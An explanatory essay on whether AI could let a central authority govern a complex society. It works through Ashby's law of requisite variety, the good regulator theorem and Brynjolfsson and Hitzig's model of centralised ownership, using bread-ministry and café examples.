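# Whether AI-powered central control can absorb the variety of a complex society

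## The question and its terms

Central control of a society means that one authority gathers information about what is happening, decides what ought to happen and gives instructions that others carry out. Economists have argued since about 1920 over whether anyone can run an economy this way. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations, have asked since the 1950s what a controller needs to control anything. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument because software can now read and answer millions of reports, which no ministry's staff could.

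Suppose a ministry supplies bread to 5,000 shops and must decide every evening how much each will receive in the morning. It classifies each shop only as having too little bread, about enough, or too much. Two shops then have nine possible combinations of conditions, ten have 59,049, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. For all 5,000 shops, the number of combinations has 2,386 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. No ministry could write a handbook with an entry for every combination.

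In practice, the ministry would instead write a rule, such as "send a van to every shop that reports too little", that covers every possible evening. The rule works as long as each shop's needs are independent of the others'. But suppose flour runs low, and 1,200 shops ask for bread when the bakeries can fill only 800 orders. Choosing which shops to supply depends on which are close together, which went short yesterday and which share a van, so the ministry has to consider combinations again. Shopkeepers also learn that reporting a shortage brings bread, and some start to report shortages they do not have.

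This dependence of one shop on another makes the ministry's job hard, but it is also the usual reason for wanting a ministry. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a headquarters and its local managers, as in a café chain, and shows that the more local decisions depend on each other, the stronger the case for a hub that picks decisions which fit together. A hub also needs fewer lines of communication. If every shop had to deal with every other, 5,000 shops would need almost 25 million links, counting each direction separately, but with a ministry in the middle they need 5,000.

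### Variety, disturbance and the regulator

The vocabulary for this problem comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. He wanted tools for treating sick brains, but he defined his terms generally enough to apply to both a thermostat and a state.

**Variety** is the number of distinct states a system can take. Because this number can grow very quickly, Ashby usually takes its base-2 logarithm and measures variety in bits. A yes-or-no question has a variety of one bit, and a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For example, in one of his exercises a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) but not their sex, while his wife can tell their sex (1 bit) but not their breed. Together they can distinguish sixteen classes of chick (4 bits).

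Each of the bread ministry's 5,000 shops contributes about 1.58 bits of variety, for a total of about 7,925 bits, or roughly a thousand characters of plain text. The shops can therefore easily report tonight's situation on a sheet of paper, although a handbook covering every possible situation would be too big. Even with a thousand goods instead of one, the nightly report would be about a megabyte, the size of a photograph. The difficulty is having a suitable answer ready for whichever situation turns up.

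That figure makes the ministry's task look easier than it is, because the ministry itself chose to count only three conditions per shop. As Ashby points out, a set's variety depends on who is observing it. A semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions, can make 64 signals, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. The baker's wife knows that the rye went stale, that Tuesday's customers come off the bus and that there is a wedding on Saturday, but the ministry's form has no place to record any of this. Anyone who puts a number on the variety of a whole society must first decide which differences count, and most of the disagreement over central control is about that decision.

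Ashby uses **constraint** for any regularity that makes the real variety smaller than it first appears. Three traffic lamps could show eight combinations, but British lights use four. If cold weather and paydays affected all the bread shops in a district alike, so that they were always in the same condition, the ministry would face about 79 bits a night across 50 districts instead of 7,925. Prediction is possible only where there is constraint, and one can fairly describe machine learning as an automated search for it.

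A **disturbance** is any event, such as a frost, a broken oven or a drivers' strike, that would push an outcome away from what the regulator wants if nothing were done. The **regulator** is whatever chooses the responses, which here means the ministry with its clerks, rules and software. The **essential variables** are the few quantities that the regulator must keep within limits. In Ashby's example of a mouse and a cat, the mouse can change posture, change temperature or lose an ear and still count as having survived, but not if it is in four pieces. Most events that affect a mouse or a country leave the essential variables within their limits.

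Good regulation is therefore hard to see from inside the regulated system. Ashby imagines testing two heated water-baths for a day and buying the one whose temperature record shows no trace of the draughts and cold objects that reached it. By the same test, a bread ministry works well if its customers cannot tell from the bread supply that a mill has burned down. Ashby also proved the law of requisite variety, which limits how far a regulator with few responses can hold off many kinds of disturbance.

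A regulator with too few responses can either reduce the variety it faces or increase its own, and much of the British management theorist Stafford Beer's work was about how to do this. **Attenuation** cuts the variety that reaches the regulator. The ministry can ask for weekly totals by region, or tell shops to report only shortages. It can also decree a single standard loaf, or forbid private baking. Weekly totals change only what the ministry sees, whereas a standard loaf changes the shops themselves. Either kind of attenuation can remove variety that matters. Beer's example was a hospital that records the average temperature of all its patients, which doesn't show which patient has a fever.

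**Amplification** increases the variety of the regulator's responses. The ministry can hire regional inspectors, write rules for thousands of clerks to apply, or use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to answer each shop separately. The minister does not personally choose these added responses, and the inspectors, clerks or agents may not choose as the minister would have.

A **central authority** is a single decision-maker that sets the goals and can overrule everyone below it. It may be a ruler, a small group, a state organ or a firm. Delegation alone does not make a system decentralised. A ministry with 500 regional offices is still a central authority if it can reverse any of their decisions and they cannot reverse its decisions.

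### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether AI would let one authority govern a society from the centre can mean whether that authority could run the economy well, keep order, or stay in power. Writers often switch between these meanings, but Ashby's definitions give a reason to keep them separate. He says that before anyone can discuss regulation, they need to know the essential variables and the limits within which to hold them: "These two must be given before all else." The three questions differ in both their variables and their limits, so each may have a different answer.

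Running an economy well has the longest list of essential variables, and a more demanding standard for "well" can make it longer. Supplying enough calories for everybody is one standard. Supplying bread people like at a price they will pay, along with new products nobody has yet thought to ask for, is a much harder one, and the centre has to track far more distinctions to meet it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) reports a computer experiment in which a simulated planner that put essential needs first and had built-in protections for rights beat two simple decision rules standing in for firms, under a scoring method the experimenters selected. They count this as a success for the benchmark but leave the institutional question unresolved, because their labels "planner" and "market" each bundle many design choices. A scoring method that gave more weight to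 invention might well have ranked the planner and the decision rules differently.

Keeping order means limiting violence, keeping roads open and getting most people to obey most laws. Much of the economy's variety doesn't matter for this goal, such as whether a shop stocks the right bread. But some things that an economic planner could ignore do matter, such as rumours, funerals and football matches.

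Staying in power may come down to a single essential variable with two states, in office or out. A ruler can stay in office while almost everything else goes badly wrong. The Soviet leadership of 1932–33 and the Chinese leadership of 1959–61 presided over famines that killed millions, and both kept power. Good harvests and an absence of protest, meanwhile, are little protection against a coup, because the dangerous disturbances often come from a few people close to the ruler, such as a general, a rival or the head of the secret police.

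The three tasks are linked, because failure at one can disrupt another. A bread shortage can start a riot, and a riot can bring down a government. The methods can also conflict. A ruler who promotes loyal managers over competent ones may be safer, but the factories may run worse. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at another. A supermarket chain that forecasts its stock well provides some evidence about running an economy and almost none about surviving a coup. Similarly, a police state's survival for forty years is little evidence that it keeps its people fed.

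### A century of the argument

The economic question came first. In *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling traces it to Vienna after the First World War, when Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown a government could plan a complex economy, and that money might even become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that without private ownership of factories, machines and land, there can be no real market prices for them, and that without those prices a planner cannot tell whether a tonne of steel does more good in a bridge or in a tractor.

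In the socialist calculation debate, Oskar Lange answered Mises in 1936 by proposing that a planning board set prices itself, then raise or lower them by trial and error as shortages and surpluses appeared. Abba Lerner developed the same idea in 1938. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 reply shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. He argued that what a planner would need to know is scattered among millions of people, and that no single mind can collect it.

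Ashby's 1956 book came from outside all this and was not about socialism, but it discusses societies. Its chapter on very large systems mentions an economist trying to prevent a slump, an ecologist fighting an infection and a psychotherapist treating a brain about as complicated as his own. Ashby says the main obstacle for all of them is usually the variety of the disturbances, not the size of the system.

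Once computers arrived, the dispute became an engineering project. In the 1960s, Soviet scientists proposed OGAS, a national computer network for planning, but the state never built it. Lange wrote in 1967 that a computer could solve a planner's equations in under a second, and that this made the market look old-fashioned. From 1971 until the military coup of 1973, Beer helped Salvador Allende's government in Chile design and partly run Cybersyn, a control network for state industry.

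Machine learning has revived the question in a different form. Lange's side had mostly hoped for faster calculation, while today's writers disagree over whether knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads can become data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that more and more of it can. A local shopkeeper, they say, might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but detailed sales data and machine learning can now give Walmart's analysts in Bentonville the advantage. Kiesling, writing after a Santa Fe Institute workshop on the calculated economy, objects that sales records are only traces of people's perception, interpretation and judgment, and that an economy depends on the judgment itself.

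One position is that AI makes central control workable, because it can turn local know-how into data that a centre can copy, and can act on more of that data than any staff could. Followers of Hayek argue that a centre cannot have the knowledge it needs, however fast its computers, because much of that knowledge exists only in the choices people make on the spot. Beer and those who build on him hold that a society can cope only if it spreads control across levels, so that self-governing units deal with most disturbances where they arise and pass up only the ones they cannot handle.

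## What Ashby's law of requisite variety proves

Whether a centre can cope alone or has to share the work with levels below it depends partly on how much any single regulator can do. Ashby proved a limit on this in chapter 11 of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, using only a game that two people could play on paper.

### The table game

Two players, D and R, can both see a table of letters. D picks a row, and R, knowing which row D picked, then picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

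| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

D stands for the disturbance, R for the regulator, and the table for the world, which the regulator takes as given. On this table, R can get any of the three outcomes every time. To always get an *a*, for example, it answers 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. For the bread ministry, D's move is a frost, a broken oven or a drivers' strike, R's move is one of the ministry's standing arrangements, and the letter is the state of tomorrow's bread supply.

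Ashby's next table, shown here with its last two columns swapped, is less kind to R.

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a | a |
| 2 | a | d | d | a |
| 3 | d | a | a | a |
| 4 | d | b | b | a |
| 5 | d | a | d | b |

If the target is *a*, R can still always win. If it is *b*, R loses whenever D plays 3, because row 3 has no *b*. If it is *c*, R always loses, because the table has no *c*. R has four moves in every case, so having many responses doesn't help when none of them leads to the target.

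If D never played 5 in this table, R could play δ every time without watching D, because δ gives an *a* against each of the first four rows. One response can deal with several disturbances whenever an outcome repeats within a column. To find out what regulation requires without such repeats, Ashby considers only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. On those tables, to keep the outcome the same, R must change its response whenever the disturbance changes.

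### The proof

In any such table with r rows and c columns, a strategy for R is a choice of one column for each row. The goal is to produce as few different outcomes as possible.

Suppose R gets outcome *k* in the first row. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so R must use a second column to get *k* in the second row and a third column to get it in the third. With c columns, R can get *k* in at most c rows. The same limit applies to every outcome, so covering all r rows takes at least r/c different outcomes.

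Ashby illustrates this with a table of nine rows and three columns, where the minimum number of outcomes the regulator R can achieve is at least r/c, the number of rows divided by the number of columns, or three. On this table R cannot do better than five, partly because one row reads *b b b* and *b* occurs in no other row. A regulator with badly matched responses will stay above the r/c minimum.

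Here is a case in which R does reach the floor, with eight disturbances and four responses.

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 2 | b | a | d | c |
| 3 | c | d | a | b |
| 4 | d | c | b | a |
| 5 | e | f | g | h |
| 6 | f | e | h | g |
| 7 | g | h | e | f |
| 8 | h | g | f | e |

R can turn the first four disturbances into *a* and the last four into *e*, but no strategy leaves only one outcome. If *a* means a normal supply of bread and *e* means a shortage, half of the disturbances will cause a shortage whatever the ministry chooses. It would need eight responses to have any chance of preventing every shortage.

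Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, all in bits, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

In the example, 3 bits minus 2 bits leaves 1 bit, which is two outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". A regulator that always gives the same response leaves the outcomes as varied as the disturbances. With two responses it can at best halve that variety, and with three it can at best cut it to a third. **Requisite variety** is the least variety of responses that could bring the outcomes within the required limits. With eight disturbances, the regulator needs 3 bits of response if only one outcome is acceptable, but 2 bits may be enough if two are.

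The bread ministry faced about 7,925 bits of disturbance a night from its 5,000 shops. If it chooses among a thousand delivery plans, its responses have only about 10 bits of variety, so at least 7,915 bits reach customers unless something else reduces the disturbance. If it instead sends each shop a small, medium or large load, its responses also have 7,925 bits, and the minimum that reaches customers falls to zero. This is why a short rule could do what no handbook could. When flour runs low, however, the ministry can't deliver most of those combinations of loads, so the variety of its responses shrinks just when it needs them most.

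### What the environment absorbs by itself

Ashby then lets the easy tables back in. On the table with five rows, a lazy R who always plays α gets *b, a, d, d, d*. Five disturbances have become three outcomes although R did nothing to bring this about. Suppose that each outcome can appear up to k times in a column. One outcome can then cover up to k times c rows, and the floor falls accordingly:

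V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R).

With eight disturbances, four responses and k equal to 2, the sum in base-2 logarithms is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so a single outcome is possible. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, calls the k term buffering.

Ashby's examples of buffering are a tortoise's shell, a tree's bark and a seal's blubber, which protect against many kinds of disturbance without having to identify them. His opposite example is a fencer without armour, who survives by watching the opponent closely and answering every thrust. Three days' flour in every bakery is also a buffer, because it covers a late delivery without the ministry needing to know.

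In one of the book's exercises, a butler expects a guest but doesn't know which of three it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits Mr A and Mr C, and gin suits Mrs B, so two responses deal with three disturbances.

### The regulator as a channel

The regulator, R, wins by letting its response depend on the move made by the disturbance, D, so the response carries information about the disturbance. Ashby concludes that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. Regulation can be limited by the information R receives or by its ability to act. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen lacks information, while a helmsman with a stuck rudder may see everything but be unable to steer.

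A second proof makes the link exact using entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which adjusts variety for how often each state occurs. A British traffic light has four signals, or 2 bits of variety. If red and green each last 25 seconds and the two signals in between last 5 seconds each, a motorist who arrives at a random moment faces about 1.65 bits of uncertainty, because two of the signals are rare.

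Write H(D) for the entropy of the disturbances, H(R) for that of the responses and H(O) for that of the outcomes. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. There are two ways of adding up the uncertainty about disturbance and response together, and they must agree:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

The rule against repeats in a column now becomes the condition that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, or H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R). Putting H(O|R) in place of H(D|R) gives

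H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R) ≤ H(R) + H(O),

and therefore

H(O) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The middle term is variation in the responses that is unrelated to the disturbances, and it raises the minimum variation in outcomes. A ministry that issues a thousand different orders at random does not lower that minimum. Responses lower it only by the amount of information they carry about the disturbances. Ashby notes that this matches Shannon's theorem that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries.

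Ashby sets a military exercise on the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. An enemy army has ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. The opposing general has ten signallers. Each sends him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries 2 bits per letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. According to the book's answers, this is at most a seventeenth of what he would need for complete regulation. Ashby then supposes that the general has complete information about the enemy and can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day. That comes to 360,000 bits, or about one twenty-eighth of the enemy army's variety.

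With 174 signallers the general could receive all the information he needs, but he still couldn't send enough orders. Ten million bits is 1.25 megabytes, which a phone can now send in about a second. Technology has therefore removed the first limit, but the second remains as long as he has to dictate every order himself. He can overcome it by letting staff officers or software decide for him, since Ashby distinguishes the controller who sets a target from the regulator that meets it.

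The exercise also counts every manoeuvre the enemy could make as variety the general must counter, including those that would make no difference to the battle. Another of Ashby's exercises infers the variety of the threats from the capacity of the controls. A ship's captain can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can take one of fifty positions each second. Together these controls carry about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten it cannot normally have more variety than that. The sea has far more, but most of it doesn't matter to the ship. Likewise, if a small government office has held some essential variable steady for years, either few disturbances threatened that variable or something outside the office absorbed the rest.

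In the game, R sees D's move before answering, but a ministry may learn that a mill has burned down only when the shops run out of bread. Ashby gives the example of a water-bath whose thermostat cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask and reacts only once the water has cooled. He shows that such a regulator can never be perfect. It gets information about disturbances only from the errors they cause, so the better it suppresses those errors, the less it gets. It must therefore allow small errors to prevent large ones.

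### Three ways out for an overloaded regulator

In chapter 13, Ashby considers regulators that face something much larger than themselves, such as an economist facing a slump. If the regulator's capacity stays the same, the law sets an absolute limit on what it can achieve, however its parts are rearranged. Merging two departments may bring a ministry closer to its limit, but not past it. Ashby notes that some regulators fail, which is extremely common among living things, and he describes three ways the others can avoid failure.

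A regulator without enough variety to meet its standards can lower them. Ashby calls this solution "somewhat trivial", but governments often use it. An economist who cannot steer the whole economy has to choose which part to steer, and an ecologist with limited means may settle for controlling outbreaks of a disease. A standard that covers a long period must also define how many failures are acceptable. Ashby notes that one win from three lottery tickets is a good result, whereas one acquittal from three murder trials is a bad one. A ministry that calls a year good if the shops were full on most days has a far easier job than one that must not allow a single hungry week.

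The regulator can also add capacity. Ashby mentions this briefly in chapter 13 and returns to it at the end of the book with another water-bath. Its owner has to correct the temperature 100 times a day for a year, choosing each time between up and down, which amounts to 36,500 bits of selection. If he can build a thermostat by making choices worth about 1,000 bits, he gets roughly 36 times as much selection as he put in. This does not break the law, which rules out magnifying a regulator's capacity directly but allows the regulator to draw on other sources. The makers of the parts supplied some of the selection, and the water supplies the rest, because its temperature reaches the thermostat without passing through the owner. He no longer makes any of the 36,500 choices. Adding capacity in this way always means adding a source of decisions other than the person at the top.

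If neither standards nor capacity can change, the only remaining option is to find a constraint in the disturbances. Ashby's favourite constraint is repetition. Suppose that in any minute a draught, a patch of sunlight or a cold object may affect the water-bath. Over 400 minutes there are 3 to the power of 400 possible sequences, a number with 191 digits. But every minute brings one of the same three events, so a rule with three lines deals with all the sequences. Ashby contrasts this with an observatory preparing for a supernova. Its director is unlikely to see a second one, so he has to plan for every possibility in advance.

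AI is relevant to the second and third of these ways out. AI agents add capacity, and machine learning searches for constraints that no clerk would notice. But machine learning can find only regularities that exist, and some social regularities disappear once people learn that an official is relying on them. A state can also create constraints by forcing people to behave alike.

### What a theorem about tables can settle

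Ashby stresses that his law "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns which arrangements of letters in a rectangle are possible, and he compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No future computer, however powerful, will therefore be an exception.

The law by itself proves nothing about any actual country. To apply it, someone has to list the disturbances, the available responses and the outcomes, and decide which outcomes are acceptable, a choice that Ashby leaves to "outside considerations". Two people can therefore accept the law in full and still disagree about whether a government can run an economy.

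The law gives a necessary but not a sufficient condition for successful regulation. A regulator with too few responses is bound to fail, but one with enough can still fail, as R did with four moves and *c* as the target.

*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who take it for an empirical truth may miss options when they design controllers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, describes it as a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. These judgements are compatible, because any theorem is a tautology once its premises are granted, and Ashby himself admitted that in simple cases his was hardly worth stating. The law is useful for testing claims of control, since anyone who claims that a small regulator is controlling a large system has to account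 for the variety the regulator can't match. Dewhurst's warning applies to people who read the law as an instruction to match variety with variety, and who might hire more inspectors when a bigger flour store would have been enough.

### Must the controller be as complex as the controlled?

Many people read the law as requiring a controller to have at least as much variety as what it controls. Gershenson (2014) states it this way in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*. His example is an industrial robot that installs four types of screw, so it must be able to distinguish four situations and act on each. If the law did require this, it would rule out central control of a society, because no ministry has as much variety as the society around it.

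Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it leaves out buffering. Its counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in quite a complicated environment with only two actions, making its random movements more frequent or less frequent.

The bacterium refutes the popular version of Ashby's law, but not his inequality. It has only two actions at any moment, but over a thousand moments these allow an enormous number of possible sequences. Its goal is also undemanding, since any place with enough food will do. The popular version wrongly assumes that the regulator must hold the outcome to a single value. Ashby's press photographer needs twenty camera settings for twenty different subjects only if every negative has to be equally sharp and equally dense. A photographer who accepts some blur can manage with fewer. The popular version also counts all the states of the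 controlled system, while V(D) in Ashby's inequality counts only the disturbances.

*Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes applying the law to institutions and nations as "more art than science". That seems fair, since nobody has written out the table for a country. *Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016) objects that the law ignores scale. A thousand muscle fibres that contract independently have a huge variety of states but cannot lift an arm. To lift it they must contract together, which removes most of that variety. A regulator may therefore have many responses that are all too small, or a few large ones that are too coarse.

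They conclude that hierarchies suit large, uniform actions, such as conventional warfare, and fail at detailed local work, which needs small groups free to decide for themselves. Part of this conclusion goes beyond any theorem about variety, because it assumes that detail is lost as reports move up a hierarchy. That was true of every hierarchy made of people, because each person had to summarise for the next. Whether it holds when software can pass every report to the top unsummarised is an empirical question. Even then, by Ashby's arithmetic, getting detailed orders back down would be the harder half of the problem.

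### The good regulator theorem

Writers on control also often cite a later paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), usually just by quoting its title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Conant and Ashby claimed to show that a regulator has to model what it regulates. If so, governing a society well would first require a model of it, and AI's ability to build models would look decisive.

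Conant and Ashby use an airport as their example. The system's states include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The control tower is the regulator, and its actions combine with the system's states to produce outcomes. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

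To prove this, suppose that in some state the tower sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, would lower the entropy, so the tower was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome. One can therefore keep a single action for each state and drop the others without changing the outcomes. This leaves a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model. Their title omits a caveat they give in the paper, that other regulators may do equally well without being models in this sense, although they will be needlessly complex.

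Conant and Ashby proved less than the word "model" suggests. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* describes a golf green whose slopes carry every ball into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal golfer always putts at the same angle, say 63 degrees. A constant angle is technically a function of the hole's location, so it counts as a model of that location under Conant and Ashby's definition, although it contains no information about it.

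Under the theorem, a regulator also scores well for any predictable outcome, good or bad, as a reader objected in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. A ministry that left every shop empty every night would have an outcome entropy of zero, and would count as optimal. Wentworth points out that the proof requires the regulator to have perfect information about the state of the system. The theorem therefore can't be used to defend central planning, because Hayek's followers dispute that a centre can have such information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), which looks for a usable definition of a model inside an AI system, sets the theorem aside because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

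Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 paper does not prove the claim in its title, and they prove a different theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment have a set of acceptable joint states that they never leave once they are in it. They show that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently on information from its sensors. The theorem covers every good regulator without the assumptions about entropy or simplicity. However, the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. For an agent that always does the same thing, the belief may be only that the world is in one of the states the agent can cope with.

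A central authority may therefore be able to hold some essential variables steady without a detailed picture of the society it governs, provided that the society absorbs most disturbances on its own. Even an excellent model of the society, however, does not give the authority more responses. In the game with eight disturbances and four responses, R can see the whole table and every move D makes, and still cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below two.

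## The case that AI makes central control workable

A centre that governs many units has to learn what they know and then direct them all at once. The best-developed argument that AI could let it do both is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of when a headquarters should own the assets its local managers use. Their predictions apply only to transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do.

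### Who should own the ovens

The model has three parties, such as a café franchiser and the managers of two of its cafés. They first agree whether the manager or the franchiser will own each café's premises and ovens. Each party then puts in effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, the three bargain over the money the cafés earn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask which ownership arrangement produces the most money in total after subtracting the cost of the effort.

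Headquarters and the two managers divide the earnings by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over all six orders in which the three could arrive one at a time. In three of these orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because the managers cannot do business with each other directly. In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she arrives last. Her reward for extra effort is therefore half of what that effort would bring her alone, plus a sixth of what it would bring in partnership with headquarters, plus a third of what it would bring with everyone present.

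Ownership matters to a manager mostly because it affects her incentive to learn about her neighbourhood. If she owns her ovens, she can profit from that knowledge even if she falls out with the franchiser. If the franchiser owns them, she earns nothing from it without a deal, so she has less reason to acquire it.

Central ownership has the advantage of coordination. When headquarters directs both cafés together, for example by sending one café's spare pastries to the other, the value of effort is multiplied by the coordination gain, λ, which is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the value a manager could get from her effort on her own, divided by the value she and headquarters would together get from it at her café. It lies between 0 and 1. A café with loyal regulars might have an α of 0.9, and one that reheats the franchiser's frozen pastries might have an α of 0.1.

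Let v be the value of a little extra effort when headquarters and one manager run that manager's café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the partnership part of her reward is λv/6, and she can earn nothing alone. If she owns her café, the two parts come to v/6 + αv/2. The part for all three together is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

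λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%, while any gain is enough if α is 0. Central ownership may still be better when the condition fails, for example when λ is 1.5 and α is 0.2, because headquarters' own effort may contribute a lot to output.

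The model so far assumes that whoever owns the ovens can use them. Suppose instead that a café is worthless without what its manager knows about her customers, and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has a deal with only one manager can then run only one café, so it can't offer that manager any gain from coordination. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the ovens, but the managers have stronger incentives if they own them, so local ownership produces more however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer this result as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

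### What AI changes in the model

AI can make that knowledge transferable. Software can now read archives and records that were once only on paper, and it can learn skills from recordings of experts at work, including where they look and what they tell customers. It also finds patterns that no person knew, as in fraud detection. If a café's local knowledge can move to headquarters along with the ovens, the earlier condition applies again, and central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI can also favor local ownership, which may become practical where it wasn't before if headquarters' expertise becomes a program that any café can use.

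A headquarters that could know everything might still be unable to attend to everything. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give it N cafés, of which it can process only K. If the managers are all alike, central ownership produces more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two cafés and a headquarters that can process both, this again equals 1 + 3α. The fraction N/K is the penalty for owning more cafés than headquarters can process. The table shows the coordination gain needed with 100 cafés and an α of 0.2.

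| Cafés headquarters can process | λ needed in the model | λ needed if the other cafés run uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the model, a headquarters that can handle ten cafés has to raise the value of effort twelvefold to justify owning all hundred, while one that can handle all hundred has to raise it by only about 20%. The high figures depend on the harsh assumption that a café headquarters owns but cannot process is worth nothing to the partnership between headquarters and the café's manager. If such a café carried on without coordination, the same algebra would give the figures in the right-hand column. Extra capacity would still favour the centre, but by less than the published formula implies.

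Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have good reason to think that AI raises K. They cite estimates that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, whereas by 2025 a language model could take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up more when needed. The bread ministry's nightly report from 5,000 shops is about a thousand characters long, so it would fit into that space hundreds of times over. But to process a café in the sense that matters for K, headquarters must also turn what it reads into decisions that fit with all its others.

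The model is about ownership and incentives inside organisations, and it doesn't carry over easily to a state. Its parties choose an arrangement together because it increases the total value, and a manager can refuse to deal with headquarters. A baker whose shop the government has seized didn't agree to the arrangement and may have nowhere else to go. No manager in the model lies to headquarters. The model uses a single λ for every combination of cafés, however many headquarters directs, an assumption Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves call "quite strong". AI could also raise α, and the threshold with it, by helping a manager run her café alone.

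Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider why some decisions might stay local even with very capable AI. Systems that learn from past cases do worst on rare ones. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to decide for itself. Laws or customs may also require a human judge or pilot. In their slides presenting the model, they grant the point about rare cases but add that it "fights the premise of the workshop". This is a fair reply at a conference about AI that can do everything, but the argument then cannot show that AI will reach that point. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though not necessarily steadily, because local decisions may work better in turbulent times.

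### Cookies and Walmart

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from shops. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters that told each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to its Bentonville headquarters by satellite in 1987, which let managers there see the sales of each product in each store as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating each store's restocking orders automatically and sharing the data with suppliers. Managers at headquarters, rather than store managers, chose what each store would sell.

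Over the same decades, American retailing became far more concentrated. The four largest retailers made under 15% of sales in the 1970s and make over 40% today, according to figures from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns for local businesses. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

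All of this evidence predates powerful AI, and they acknowledge that past trends may not predict its effects. The concentration figures are also weaker evidence than the two companies' histories, because they measure the market share of a few firms, not who makes the decisions inside each firm. Four chains could let every store manager choose their own stock and still have 40% of the market. Cheap imports, mergers and large out-of-town stores could all raise the figure without changing who decides.

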